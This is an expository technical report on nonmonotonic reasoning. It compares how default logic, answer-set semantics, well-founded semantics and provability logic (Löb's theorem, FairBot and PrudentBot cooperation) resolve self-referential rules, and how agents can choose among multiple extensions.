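For a program, an atom enters the new lower bound if every candidate between the old bounds yields it, and it stays in the upper bound if at least one does. Replacing A with U gives the "ultimate" version of each account.

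An example is the program P ← P, P ← not P. The first rule yields P from any candidate that contains P, and the second yields it from any candidate that doesn't, so the ultimate solution contains P. In the standard version, P is undecided and there is no answer set, even though the one-rule program "P" has the same operator. In the ultimate version, two programs with the same operator always have the same solutions.

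This version is harder to compute because one has to check whether an atom's conditions hold in every candidate, which amounts to testing whether a formula is a logical truth. Finding a program's well-founded solution takes polynomially many of these tests, while the standard version takes polynomial time in all. Deciding whether a stable solution exists is NP-complete in the standard version, but here it is as hard as the same question for default logic. The added difficulty disappears for many ordinary programs, for example if no rule has more than two conditions, or if no atom is the conclusion of more than some fixed number of rules. Stratified programs have the same solution under both versions.

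The ultimate well-founded solution can also leave questions open. Under ¬K P → P, P follows from a candidate without P but not from a candidate with P, so P remains undecided. Suppose we also add the rules "if I take the left road, I reach the town" and "if I take the right road, I reach the town" to the mutually excluding pair. Every extension then contains "I reach the town", but by a new calculation the ultimate well-founded solution leaves it undecided, because the bounds still allow a candidate in which the traveller takes neither road.

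### Bounds that are too coarse

A more serious failure involves no loop at all. Vanbesien, Bogaerts and Denecker (2025), in *Approximation Fixpoint Theory with Refined Approximation Spaces*, discuss the premises

- Q ↔ ¬K P
- R ↔ ¬K Q.

The theory gives no information about whether P is true, so the agent should not derive P. It should then conclude Q and, since it now derives Q, conclude that R is false. Yet even the ultimate well-founded solution leaves all of this undecided. Gelfond's guarantee does not cover the theory, even though it looks layered. His upper layers allow only rules that conclude basic sentences, and Q ↔ ¬K P also works as a rule for concluding that Q is *false*.

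The pairs of bounds cause the problem. The agent first restricts itself to belief states without P, some of which contain Q and others ¬Q. A single upper bound must contain everything that any of these states contains. The only state with both Q and ¬Q is the inconsistent one, which contains every sentence, including P. The bound therefore excludes nothing, and the agent loses its restriction to states without P.

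Vanbesien and colleagues replace the pairs with sets that they call flowers, which have one lower bound but may have several maximal states. A flower can represent "all belief states without P" exactly, and the agent then derives Q and ¬R in two further steps. An "undecided" in the older results from the ultimate version can therefore come from the form of the bounds rather than from the theory, because "most precise" meant only the most precise operator on pairs. Finer bounds generally take more computation, so Vanbesien and colleagues suggest starting with coarse bounds and refining them where the answer is too weak, since one can continue from the coarse result.

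Shen and Eiter raise a different complaint, about programs whose conditions count atoms or add up numbers. For some of these programs, the three-valued method is cautious enough to reject sets of atoms that are minimal and well-supported by Shen and Eiter's definition. Every answer set it accepts also meets that standard.

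## Provability in arithmetic: the view from Löb's theorem

Suppose the traveller at the fork is a program that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic and chooses a road according to what it finds. Its self-knowledge is limited to what Peano arithmetic can prove about proofs in Peano arithmetic, so □P ("P is provable") replaces Moore's K P. In the logic of □, each of the test rules has exactly one solution, which leaves nothing undecided. Some of these solutions differ from those of every logic described so far.

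### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

The sentences of Peano arithmetic are about numbers, so Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and proof a code number. Checking whether a text is a correct proof of a given sentence is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check as a relation between numbers. □P then means that some number codes a proof of P.

Martin Löb isolated three facts about □ in 1955, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as follows:

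- Exhibiting: if the system proves P, it also proves □P.
- Joining: the system proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- Reflecting: the system proves □P → □□P.

If the system proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check the proof of P. It can also prove that proofs of P → Q and P combine into a proof of Q, and that if P is provable, so is □P. But if the system does not prove P, it does not follow that it proves ¬□P.

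Arithmetic also allows self-reference. Gödel's diagonal lemma states that if arithmetic can express a property of sentences, then some sentence S is provably equivalent to "S has this property". A program can contain a description of its own source code by a similar trick, so a proof searcher can look for proofs about itself.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel used the lemma to construct a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and showed that it is true but unprovable. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. Such a sentence is the arithmetical form of the self-supporting rule, and its definition seems to allow either answer. Löb showed that it must be provable. This follows from his more general theorem that if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

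The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. We assume that the system proves □P → P.
2. By the diagonal lemma, it proves S ↔ (□S → P).
3. Inside the system, suppose □S. By exhibiting and joining, the conditional □S → P is then provable too. By reflecting, □S is also provable. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of P. The system therefore proves □S → □P.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give □S → P.
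5. This conditional is equivalent to S, so the system proves S.
6. By exhibiting, it proves □S, and step 4 then gives P.

In step 3, we work out what would follow if S had a proof, before we have one. Reiter's version of the rule, "from P, infer P", does not allow this, because we can use it only after deriving P. Still, the result is an ordinary finite proof in which every line follows from axioms or earlier lines. P therefore has a derivation, which the self-supported belief in Moore's second expansion lacked.

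The theorem applies only if the system that proves □P → P is the same system whose provability □ expresses. If we add □P → P to Peano arithmetic as a new axiom while □ still means provability from the old axioms, P need not follow. For example, if P is a contradiction, written ⊥, the new axiom □⊥ → ⊥ means that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and adding it does not produce a contradiction.

A program's own behaviour meets the condition without a new axiom. Suppose the traveller's code tells it to search for a proof of P, the statement that it takes the left road, and to take that road if it finds one. Running the code is a computation, and Peano arithmetic can prove facts about computations. It therefore proves □P → P from the code, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. In the placebo example, the link between optimism and recovery is a fact about bodies, so someone has to add it as a premise.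 Löb's theorem then applies only if □ stands for provability with that premise included.

Löb's theorem also limits how far a system can prove that what it proves is true. A consistent proof searcher proves □φ → φ only for those φ that it proves anyway, whereas Moore's ideal agent believes Kφ → φ for every φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is misguided to compare the strength of provability and knowledge, or to combine them in one modal system.

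### Why there is exactly one solution

GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is the logic Doyle called G. It extends propositional logic with □, the joining principle, the rule that □A is a theorem whenever A is, and Löb's theorem in the form □(□P → P) → □P. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the principles about □ that Peano arithmetic can prove for all sentences. An algorithm can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL, but no algorithm can decide whether a sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic.

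Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem for GL in 1975. If P appears only under □ in a formula F(P), then there is a sentence H, not containing P, such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). Any two solutions of this equation are provably equivalent. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers who model agents in this way, gives the version for several equations at once. It adds that the solution is unique among all sentences of arithmetic, including those that GL cannot express.

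Possible-worlds models explain why no guess is needed. In a model of GL, □P is true at a world if P is true at every world accessible from it. No world is accessible from itself, and every chain of accessible worlds ends. For equations with no other letters, we can number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each world access exactly those with lower numbers. World 0 accesses none, so □P is true there whatever P is. The equation then settles P at world 0, which settles □P at world 1, which settles P at world 1, and so on upward. In Moore's logic, by contrast, all the worlds the agent leaves open are accessible from one another and from themselves. Whether K P is true depends on the same worlds that the rule is supposed to select, so we have to guess.

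The theorem requires an equivalence because a conditional can have many solutions. For instance, any theorem P satisfies ¬□P → P. Reading a rule as an equivalence means that P is true only if the rule's condition holds, which suits a program whose code determines when it acts. The table gives the solutions of the three test rules in this form. The row-by-row method and the result for the mutually excluding pair are new calculations for this report.

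| Equations | World 0 | World 1 | All higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ↔ □P | P true | P true | P true |
| P ↔ ¬□P | P false | P true | P true |
| P ↔ ¬□Q and Q ↔ ¬□P | both false | both true | both true |

The system proves a sentence of this kind if the sentence is true in every world. If it is false only in some of the lowest worlds, it is true but unprovable.

By Löb's theorem, the self-supporting rule makes P provable. The self-defeating rule makes P equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The courier who takes the left road only if he cannot prove that he will does take it, but he never proves that he will. Moore's logic and Reiter's have no solution for the self-defeating rule. In arithmetic, ¬□P can be true without being provable, so P is true but is not a theorem.

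For the mutually excluding pair, P and Q are each equivalent to the consistency statement. The traveller proves neither, so both conditions are met and both conclusions are true, and the rules no longer exclude each other. Symmetry alone would have ruled out a choice between them, because exchanging P and Q leaves the equations unchanged. If there is only one solution, it must therefore treat P and Q alike.

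### What uniqueness costs

The calculation depends on world 0, where everything is provable, including contradictions. The formula ¬□Q is therefore false there for every Q, so it is never a theorem. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets this limit on proofs of unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the limit from the axioms in the form □¬□Q → □R, for any Q and R.

Adding the missing self-knowledge as a principle does not help. Moore's agent satisfies ¬K Q → K¬K Q. Suppose we add the corresponding principle, ¬□Q → □¬□Q, to GL. Taking Q for R in the formula above gives □¬□Q → □Q. Together these give ¬□Q → □Q, and hence □Q, for every Q. With ⊥ as Q, the system proves its own inconsistency. An agent therefore cannot combine Moore's complete knowledge of its own ignorance with GL's guarantee of a unique solution unless it proves itself inconsistent.

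A program can still act on a failed search, as Prolog does, without first proving that the search will fail. The limit matters when the program, or another program reasoning in the same system, has to predict this behaviour by proof.

### FairBot

Proofs about another agent's behaviour first became important in work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players can each cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Several researchers had proposed a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, but CliqueBot defects against a version of itself written in a different programming language.

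Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that they cooperate. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates".

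1. From the code, Peano arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for. The argument uses no facts about the code except the two conditionals, so the programs may be written in different languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs may even search in different formal systems, including ones that contradict each other, as long as both systems share a core in which the argument works.

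### The same rules in the other logics

In the notation for self-knowledge, the two programs follow the rules K B → A and K A → B. Solving these rules in the other logics requires a short new calculation.

Moore's logic allows two expansions. In one, the agent believes neither A nor B, so neither rule applies and nothing requires it to believe either. In the other, it believes both, so both rules apply and derive both beliefs. It cannot believe only one, because the rules would then require the other. Believing both corresponds to mutual cooperation and believing neither to mutual defection, since each program defects when it derives nothing.

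In default logic the rules become B : true / A and A : true / B. Each prerequisite can be derived only through the other, so the only extension contains just the truths of logic, and both programs defect. The answer-set program A ← B, B ← A gives the same result, since its only answer set is empty.

The next table collects the test cases. "Minimal knowledge" is Halpern and Moses's account, and the last column gives the solutions when the rules are read as equivalences about □. For the row with both rules for P, the equivalence is P ↔ (□P ∨ ¬□P), and its solution is another new calculation.

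| Rules | Moore | Minimal knowledge | Reiter and answer sets | Well-founded | Provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K P → P | two: P, or no opinion | no opinion | P not derived | P not derived | P provable |
| ¬K P → P | none | P | none | undecided | P true, unprovable |
| K P → P and ¬K P → P | P | P | none | undecided; P in the ultimate version | P provable |
| ¬K P → Q and ¬K Q → P | two: P, or Q | two states tie | two: P, or Q | both undecided | both true, neither provable |
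| K B → A and K A → B | two: both, or no opinion | no opinion | neither derived | neither derived | both provable |

The Kripke-Kleene construction leaves every row undecided.

The last row shows the sharpest disagreement. Provability logic and default logic both require a derivation for every conclusion, but two FairBots cooperate in provability logic and defect in default logic because the two logics describe different kinds of reasoner. A reasoner that can only apply "from B, infer A" as a rule of inference must derive B first, and when B in turn depends on A, it derives neither. FairBot searches for proofs in a system that can also reason *about* such rules, which is enough to prove mutual cooperation. Since Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as a proof searcher in Peano arithmetic, its cooperation is a theorem, and the other logics give wrong predictions for it.

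Barasz and colleagues also prefer provability because it avoids a problem with an earlier approach. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge had looked for fixed points among strategies that depend on each other's output, but many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so their approach does not give the programs an algorithm to follow. The fixed-point theorem for GL ensures a determinate outcome between any two "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponent's behaviour towards them and towards certain simpler agents. A computer can work out this outcome from the agents' formulas.

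### PrudentBot and a stronger system

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, a system called PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

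CooperateBot fails the check about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, so the Löbian argument applies again, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

The check needs PA+1 because an agent that uses only Peano arithmetic cannot prove that its own search for a proof will fail. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Predicting this requires proving that no such proof exists, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any statement is unprovable in Peano arithmetic. PA+1 can prove it here because its added axiom is that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and since DefectBot provably defects, a proof that it cooperates would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic for both checks, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

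An agent also needs a third party like this for its test. Suppose that a modal agent looks only at how its opponent behaves towards it, and that Peano arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Peano arithmetic then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with CooperateBot too.

### Searches with a limit

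No computer can run FairBot as described so far, because a search for a proof that does not exist would never end. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, let the agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement is provable. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, replaces the oracle with a search through all proofs of at most k characters. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. If the system proves

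for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then, beyond some threshold, it proves p(k) for every k. The length limit f(k) has to grow sufficiently fast. In a system where checking a proof takes effort proportional to its length, it is enough for f(k) to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

The Löbian argument is a single general proof that covers every large k. To apply it to a particular k, we only have to add that number to the proof. The logarithm appears because the number of digits in k is proportional to log k. For large k, the completed proof therefore fits within k characters. Taking p(k) to be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" shows that the copies cooperate once k is large enough.

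The result extends to programs that are not copies of each other. Critch calls a program fair, roughly, if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, with longer proofs allowed for opponents with longer code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits on proof length are large enough, even if the limits differ.

Few people expect the programs to cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and about 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. Most imagined an endless regress, a proof that the program proves that the program proves, and so on. Löb's argument avoids the regress with one self-referential sentence, which here amounts to "If the agents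 verify this sentence, they will cooperate."

Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, a counterpart to FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies with a large limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more trusting than FairBot. The same argument applies with "defect" in place of "cooperate", since whichever action the programs try to prove becomes provable. Default logic gets both cases wrong because it derives nothing and so predicts the fallback action, which is defection for FairBot and cooperation for CUPOD. The limit does have to be large. A billion characters are plenty, but with 10, CUPOD cannot even complete a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates with it.

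Critch and colleagues conjectured that a bounded FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a particular extension of Peano arithmetic, with all results checked by the proof assistant Lean. In this system, swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof into another proof of the same length. FairBot's search for a proof that CUPOD cooperates and CUPOD's search for a proof that FairBot defects therefore either both succeed or both fail. In either case, the programs choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

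A length limit also changes what an agent can know about its own failed searches. If a statement P has no proof of at most k characters, the system can prove this by a finite check, but that proof may itself be longer than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, within k characters, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false, so it defects. If the system had a short enough proof that the search fails, it could extend it to a proof within k characters that the program defects, and the search would have found that proof.

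Logicians do not know how much longer the proof of failure has to be. One example is the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. Its shortest proof has at least n^ε characters for some positive ε, but whether about n characters are enough is an open problem. The outcome of some matches depends on the answer. For example, one opponent searches for a proof that it is playing CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. To cooperate with this opponent, a bounded FairBot needs to prove within k characters that a search of k characters fails. PrudentBot handled the same problem by using PA+1, but a bounded agent can only increase its search limit.

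All these results assume that the programs can read each other's code perfectly. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, therefore calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept. The Löbian mechanism can also make harmful conclusions about an agent's own actions provable, as in the "spurious proofs" discussed later.

### Reading "not" as "unprovable"

Prolog's "not P" means that a search for P has failed, which suggests translating it as ¬□P and explaining it with GL. Gabbay (1991) did this in *Modal provability foundations for negation by failure*. According to *Constructive Provability Logic* (Simmons and Toninho, 2012), he showed that GL is a natural choice for justifying negation in a classical account based on truth in models. Balbiani (1992) started from Keith Clark's completion, which turns a program's rules for an atom into an "if and only if" statement. He translated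 it into modal logic and used the translation to prove that negation as failure is sound and complete. The translation also characterizes unprovability in logic programs and the accepted meaning of stratified programs.

Simmons and Toninho wanted an account based on proofs alone. Their example is a graph whose only edge joins a and b and can be followed in either direction. The program derives a path from a to a, by way of b, but no edge from a to a. A rule in a higher layer then concludes "no edge" wherever there is a path but no edge. In their logic each layer is a world, and □Q at the higher world means that Q is provable at the lower one. Once nothing new can be derived in the lower layer, any atom not yet derived is unprovable there, and the higher layer can use this fact.

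The higher layer therefore proves statements of the form ¬□Q, which Peano arithmetic cannot do about itself. Like PA+1 reasoning about Peano arithmetic, it reasons about a separate, weaker stage of proof. Its □ also depends on the premises. Adding Q to the lower layer can remove a conclusion from the higher one, so Simmons and Toninho have to restrict the usual rule that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. This answers part of Doyle's objection that GL describes provability from one fixed set of axioms.

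The account is limited to stratified programs. This excludes the self-defeating rule and the mutually excluding pair, although Simmons and Toninho note that each rule of the pair is stratified on its own. The older semantics already gave the same results as one another for stratified programs.

This use of provability logic also does not bring Löbian cooperation into logic programming. Simmons and Toninho's logic does have Löb's rule, which says that if □A → A is a theorem, so is A. But their translation puts □ only in front of atoms from lower layers. The rules A ← B and B ← A belong to a single layer, so the translation leaves them as ordinary conditionals without □, and the program derives neither A nor B.

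## When several sets of conclusions are acceptable

The mutually excluding pair, ¬K P → Q and ¬K Q → P, has two solutions in Moore's logic, in Reiter's and in answer-set semantics, and nothing in these logics favours either one. An agent with such rules needs a policy for what to do next, and researchers disagree about the right policy, partly because they disagree about what the solutions represent.

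### What an extension represents

Reiter saw each extension as a position that a rational reasoner could hold. Hanks and McDermott (1986) report in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* that, in his view, a reasoner selects one extension and reasons within it until new information forces it to select another.

Denecker and colleagues disagree. An agent with incomplete knowledge considers several worlds possible, and a single set of worlds can represent that. They think several such sets would represent an agent "that does not know what to believe".

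The standard test case is Richard Nixon, the US president, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Most Quakers are doves and most Republicans are hawks. Nobody is both a dove and a hawk, but some people are neither. Written as normal defaults, the two generalizations produce one extension in which Nixon is a dove and another in which he is a hawk. Denecker and colleagues think that it is more rational to apply neither default and leave the matter open than to accept either extension. A default is useful if it probably holds for someone about whom we know nothing else, but we know in advance that at least one of these defaults fails for Nixon. We have no basis for deciding which one, and perhaps both fail.

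A traveller at a fork can't avoid choosing by suspending judgement about P (taking the left road) and Q (taking the right), because he would then stay where he is, which is also a course of action with its own drawbacks. His choice also affects the facts. If he settles on the extension with P, he takes the left road and so makes P true, whereas deciding that Nixon was a hawk does not make him one. Tossing a coin is a good way to choose between two equally good roads, though it provides no evidence about Nixon.

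A credulous reasoner accepts conclusions that other extensions contradict, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what all extensions share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credulous reasoning provides an overview of the options, from which an agent can choose by its preferences and values. Sceptical reasoning, it says, finds the uncontested conclusions that an agent can safely add to its beliefs.

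### Picking one solution

The word "credulous" covers two policies. A reasoner can pick one extension and believe everything in it, or it can accept every sentence that belongs to at least one extension. Under the second policy, it accepts both "Nixon is a hawk" and "Nixon is a dove", so the result is useful as a list of options but not as a set of beliefs.

Picking one extension works well for a lone traveller. Suppose he picks the extension with P and records P as a fact. A short new calculation shows that this blocks the default : ¬P / Q and leaves only the extension he picked. If he recomputes his conclusions halfway along the road, he gets the same answer.

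The policy can fail when two agents have to match. Suppose that two drivers meet on a narrow mountain road. They pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right. Each driver has these rules:

- If I do not derive that we both keep left, we both keep right.
- If I do not derive that we both keep right, we both keep left.

Each driver's theory has two extensions, and either is safe if both drivers pick it. If one picks "left" and the other "right", they collide, although neither has made a mistake in logic. If each driver chooses by tossing a coin independently, this happens half the time. Moore's guarantee that true premises lead to true beliefs does not apply, because the rules are false when the drivers choose separately.

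A shared convention would solve the problem, because if both drivers apply the same rules in the same order, they reach the same extension. But each driver then has to know how the other reasons. Morgenstern, in *Nonmonotonic Logics*, describes this as a major obstacle to using these logics for several agents, because an agent must know what the others do *not* believe. For example, one driver may have a report of ice on the left that blocks a rule the other expects him to apply.

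The well-founded semantics gives drivers with the same premises the same solution, but it leaves both "left" and "right" undecided, so they still need another way to choose.

### Keeping what every solution shares

Hanks and McDermott count a sentence as a consequence of a theory only if it belongs to every extension. They argue that otherwise a theory with one sensible extension and one absurd one would be accepted as an adequate description of a problem, although nothing in the theory distinguishes the two.

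At the fork, the extensions share "P or Q" and its consequences. The traveller therefore learns that he takes one of the roads, but he cannot follow the instruction "go left or right" without choosing. The shared conclusions are not an extension themselves, because if he concluded "P or Q" but neither P nor Q, both of his rules would apply and he would derive both P and Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that the shared part of several extensions need not be an extension.

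Still, "P or Q" can guide an agent that has a separate way to choose. Brink (1994) similarly argues in *Moral conflict and its structure* that when two obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, the only remaining obligation is to fulfil one or the other, so fulfilling either is enough. On this account, sceptical reasoning determines which actions are acceptable, and the agent can then choose among them by any method.

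The sceptical policy is less cautious about beliefs than it sounds. Both of Nixon's extensions contain "Nixon is a hawk or a dove", so a sceptical reasoner accepts it, but Denecker and colleagues consider it quite possible that he was neither. Logicians call such a sentence a floating conclusion because the extensions support it by different, conflicting arguments. The usual example adds that hawks and doves are both politically active, so every extension contains the conclusion that Nixon was too.

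Floating conclusions can be dangerous. Suppose two messengers tell the truck driver that workers have made the bridge safe. One says the workers replaced the old piers with steel, and the other says they kept the piers and reinforced them with stone. If the driver trusts each messenger by default, the bridge is safe in both extensions. But at least one messenger is wrong, and if both are, the driver has no evidence that the bridge is safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Horty accepts floating conclusions when drawing conclusions is valuable and the consequences of error are minor, but avoids them as those consequences become more serious.

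A stricter sceptic accepts a conclusion only if the same argument for it appears in every extension. That rules out "the bridge is safe" and "Nixon was political". The well-founded semantics is also stricter here. By a new calculation, it applies neither default about Nixon and leaves even "hawk or dove" undecided, the result Denecker and colleagues recommend.

### Saving a shared conclusion

One might expect that an agent could at least store a conclusion shared by all its extensions and use it later as a premise. The logician David Makinson found a counterexample, which has no facts and two defaults:

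- : P / P
- P or Q : ¬P / ¬P

The traveller assumes that he takes the left road (P) unless he derives otherwise. If he derives that he takes the left or the right road (P or Q), he assumes that he does not take the left unless he derives otherwise. The table shows what these two defaults yield before and after he stores "P or Q". The row-by-row check is new, but the extensions agree with those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

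| Guess | Result with no facts | Result with "P or Q" stored |
|---|---|---|
| the facts alone | contradiction | contradiction |
| the facts and P | P (agrees) | P (agrees) |
| the facts and ¬P | only truths of logic | ¬P and Q (agrees) |
| every sentence | only truths of logic | P or Q |

At first the only extension contains P, and therefore "P or Q". The guess with ¬P fails because it blocks the first default, and without P the traveller can't derive "P or Q", which the second default needs. Once he has stored "P or Q" as a fact, the second default no longer depends on P and produces a second extension, in which he takes the right road. A sceptical reasoner therefore loses the conclusion P by adding as a fact something it had already concluded.

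Makinson's example violates cautious monotony, the principle that if a theory yields both A and B, adding A as a premise should not remove B. Logicians commonly regard this principle as a basic requirement even for nonmonotonic reasoning. Both defaults in the example are normal, so using only normal defaults does not guarantee cautious monotony.

The trouble arises because the traveller stored "P or Q" without recording that it was derived from P. In the new extension, "P or Q" helps to support ¬P. An agent that saves its results should therefore also record the assumptions behind each one, and withdraw the result if it gives up those assumptions. In the late 1970s, Doyle built programs that kept such records.

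An agent that keeps to one extension does not need this precaution. Storing a member of an extension never destroys that extension, because the same defaults still apply and the new fact adds nothing to it. This argument is new here but follows directly from Reiter's definition. Storing can only create further extensions, so the agent is at risk only if it chooses again after each save. It could then pick P, store "P or Q", choose again and end up with ¬P.

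Logicians have also looked for definitions under which saving conclusions is always safe. In 1999, Aldo Antonelli proposed a three-valued kind of extension that satisfies cautious monotony. The well-founded semantics also avoids the problem in Makinson's example, but in a less helpful way. According to another new calculation, it leaves P undecided from the start, so "P or Q" is never derived and there is nothing to save.

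### Ranking the rules

If one rule has priority over another, the agent may not have to choose between extensions. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults* describes how he ranks defaults. If the rule about Quakers outranks the rule about Republicans, the only extension left is the one in which Nixon is a pacifist.

But the two defaults do not supply this ranking. One possible source is specificity, which favours the rule about department chairs over the one about professors. Others are the reliability of whoever supplied the rule and, in law, the principles that higher laws override lower ones and later laws override earlier ones. None of these helps with Nixon, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subset of the other.

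Horty applies the same tools to reasons for action. Suppose the traveller has promised to visit a friend on the left road and another on the right, but has time for only one visit. Each promise is a default reason to make that visit, which holds unless something defeats it. The two promises give two extensions, one for each visit. Horty considers two ways to decide what the traveller ought to do. If an obligation needs support from only one extension, he ought to go left and he ought to go right, which is a genuine moral conflict. If it needs support from every extension, he ought only to go left or right, as Brink argues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach can describe moral dilemmas without treating the conflicting rules as inconsistent or the conflict as merely apparent.

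In an earlier paper, *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), Horty also lets an agent work out the ranking by default reasoning. The traveller might have the rules "an older promise comes first" and "a promise to a sick friend comes first". If the older promise is to the sick friend, the rules agree on which promise comes first. If it is to the healthy friend, they conflict, and there are again two extensions unless one rule is ranked above the other.

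Horty can also represent reasons that weaken other reasons. If an object looks red, we conclude by default that it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it makes its appearance poor evidence of its colour, without giving us a reason to think it is some other colour. Horty represents this with a second default that lowers the priority of the first so far that the first no longer applies.

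Even a complete ranking may not settle what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an abstract example with three rules, which we can turn into orders for a ferryman when the river is high. From lowest to highest priority, they are:

- If the river is high, run the ferry.
- If the river is high, keep the lamp dark.
- If the ferry runs, light the lamp.

One method always applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition the agent has already derived. At the start the ferryman knows only that the river is high, so he keeps the lamp dark and then runs the ferry. The top-ranked order then becomes relevant, but he can no longer follow it without contradiction. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter think he should run the ferry and light the lamp, and Horty defends the same answer for commands. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub regard such a set of rules as incoherent. Leaving the ferry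 tied up with its lamp dark would satisfy both of the higher-ranked orders. So a designer who supplies a ranking must also say how the agent should use it.

### The Yale shooting problem

In Nixon's case two rules visibly conflict. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, found an unwanted extension where no conflict was apparent. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Their theory contains these premises:

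- Loading the gun makes it loaded.
- Shooting a person with a loaded gun kills them, and is therefore "abnormal" with respect to their being alive.
- A fact that is true before an event remains true afterwards, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

The only default is to assume that an event is not abnormal with respect to a fact. This assumption is meant to solve the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone.

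In the expected extension, the gun stays loaded while the shooter waits, and the victim dies. We get a second extension if we begin by assuming that the shot is not abnormal with respect to the victim's being alive. The gun then cannot have been loaded when it was fired, and since it was loaded before the wait, waiting must have unloaded it. Each extension contains exactly one abnormality, so we cannot choose between them by counting. A sceptical reasoner concludes only that the victim is alive or dead after the shot, while a credulous one may conclude that waiting unloaded the gun.

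Making the assumptions forward in time leads to the extension in which the victim dies, and making them backward leads to the one in which he survives. Hanks and McDermott therefore wanted to prefer extensions in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, a criterion they took from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. They saw no way to express it in Reiter's default rules. They also noted that the criterion has limits, since if years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They concluded that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", and that the logic merely restates a choice justified on other grounds.

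Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Hanks and McDermott's example did not test Reiter's own solution to the frame problem. Reiter had proposed the default that whatever is true before an action is still true afterwards if it is consistent to assume so. Hanks and McDermott instead used a default about abnormality.

A new calculation shows that Reiter's default is not enough by itself. If we write the effect of the shot as an ordinary conditional, "if the gun is loaded at the shot, the victim is not alive afterwards", the reasoner can assume by default that the victim stays alive and infer that the gun was not loaded, which brings back the unwanted extension. If we instead write the effect as a rule of inference that can only be used to infer "the victim is not alive" from "the gun is loaded", no rule leads to the conclusion that the gun is unloaded,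 so no extension contains it.

This also explains why Prolog gave the right answer when Peter Mott, a philosopher at the University of Lancaster, wrote the story as a Prolog program in *Default non-monotonic logic*. Mott did not know how to characterize what Prolog had done. In his program, whether a fact holds at one moment depends on what was and was not derived about earlier moments. The program is therefore stratified, so it has exactly one answer set.

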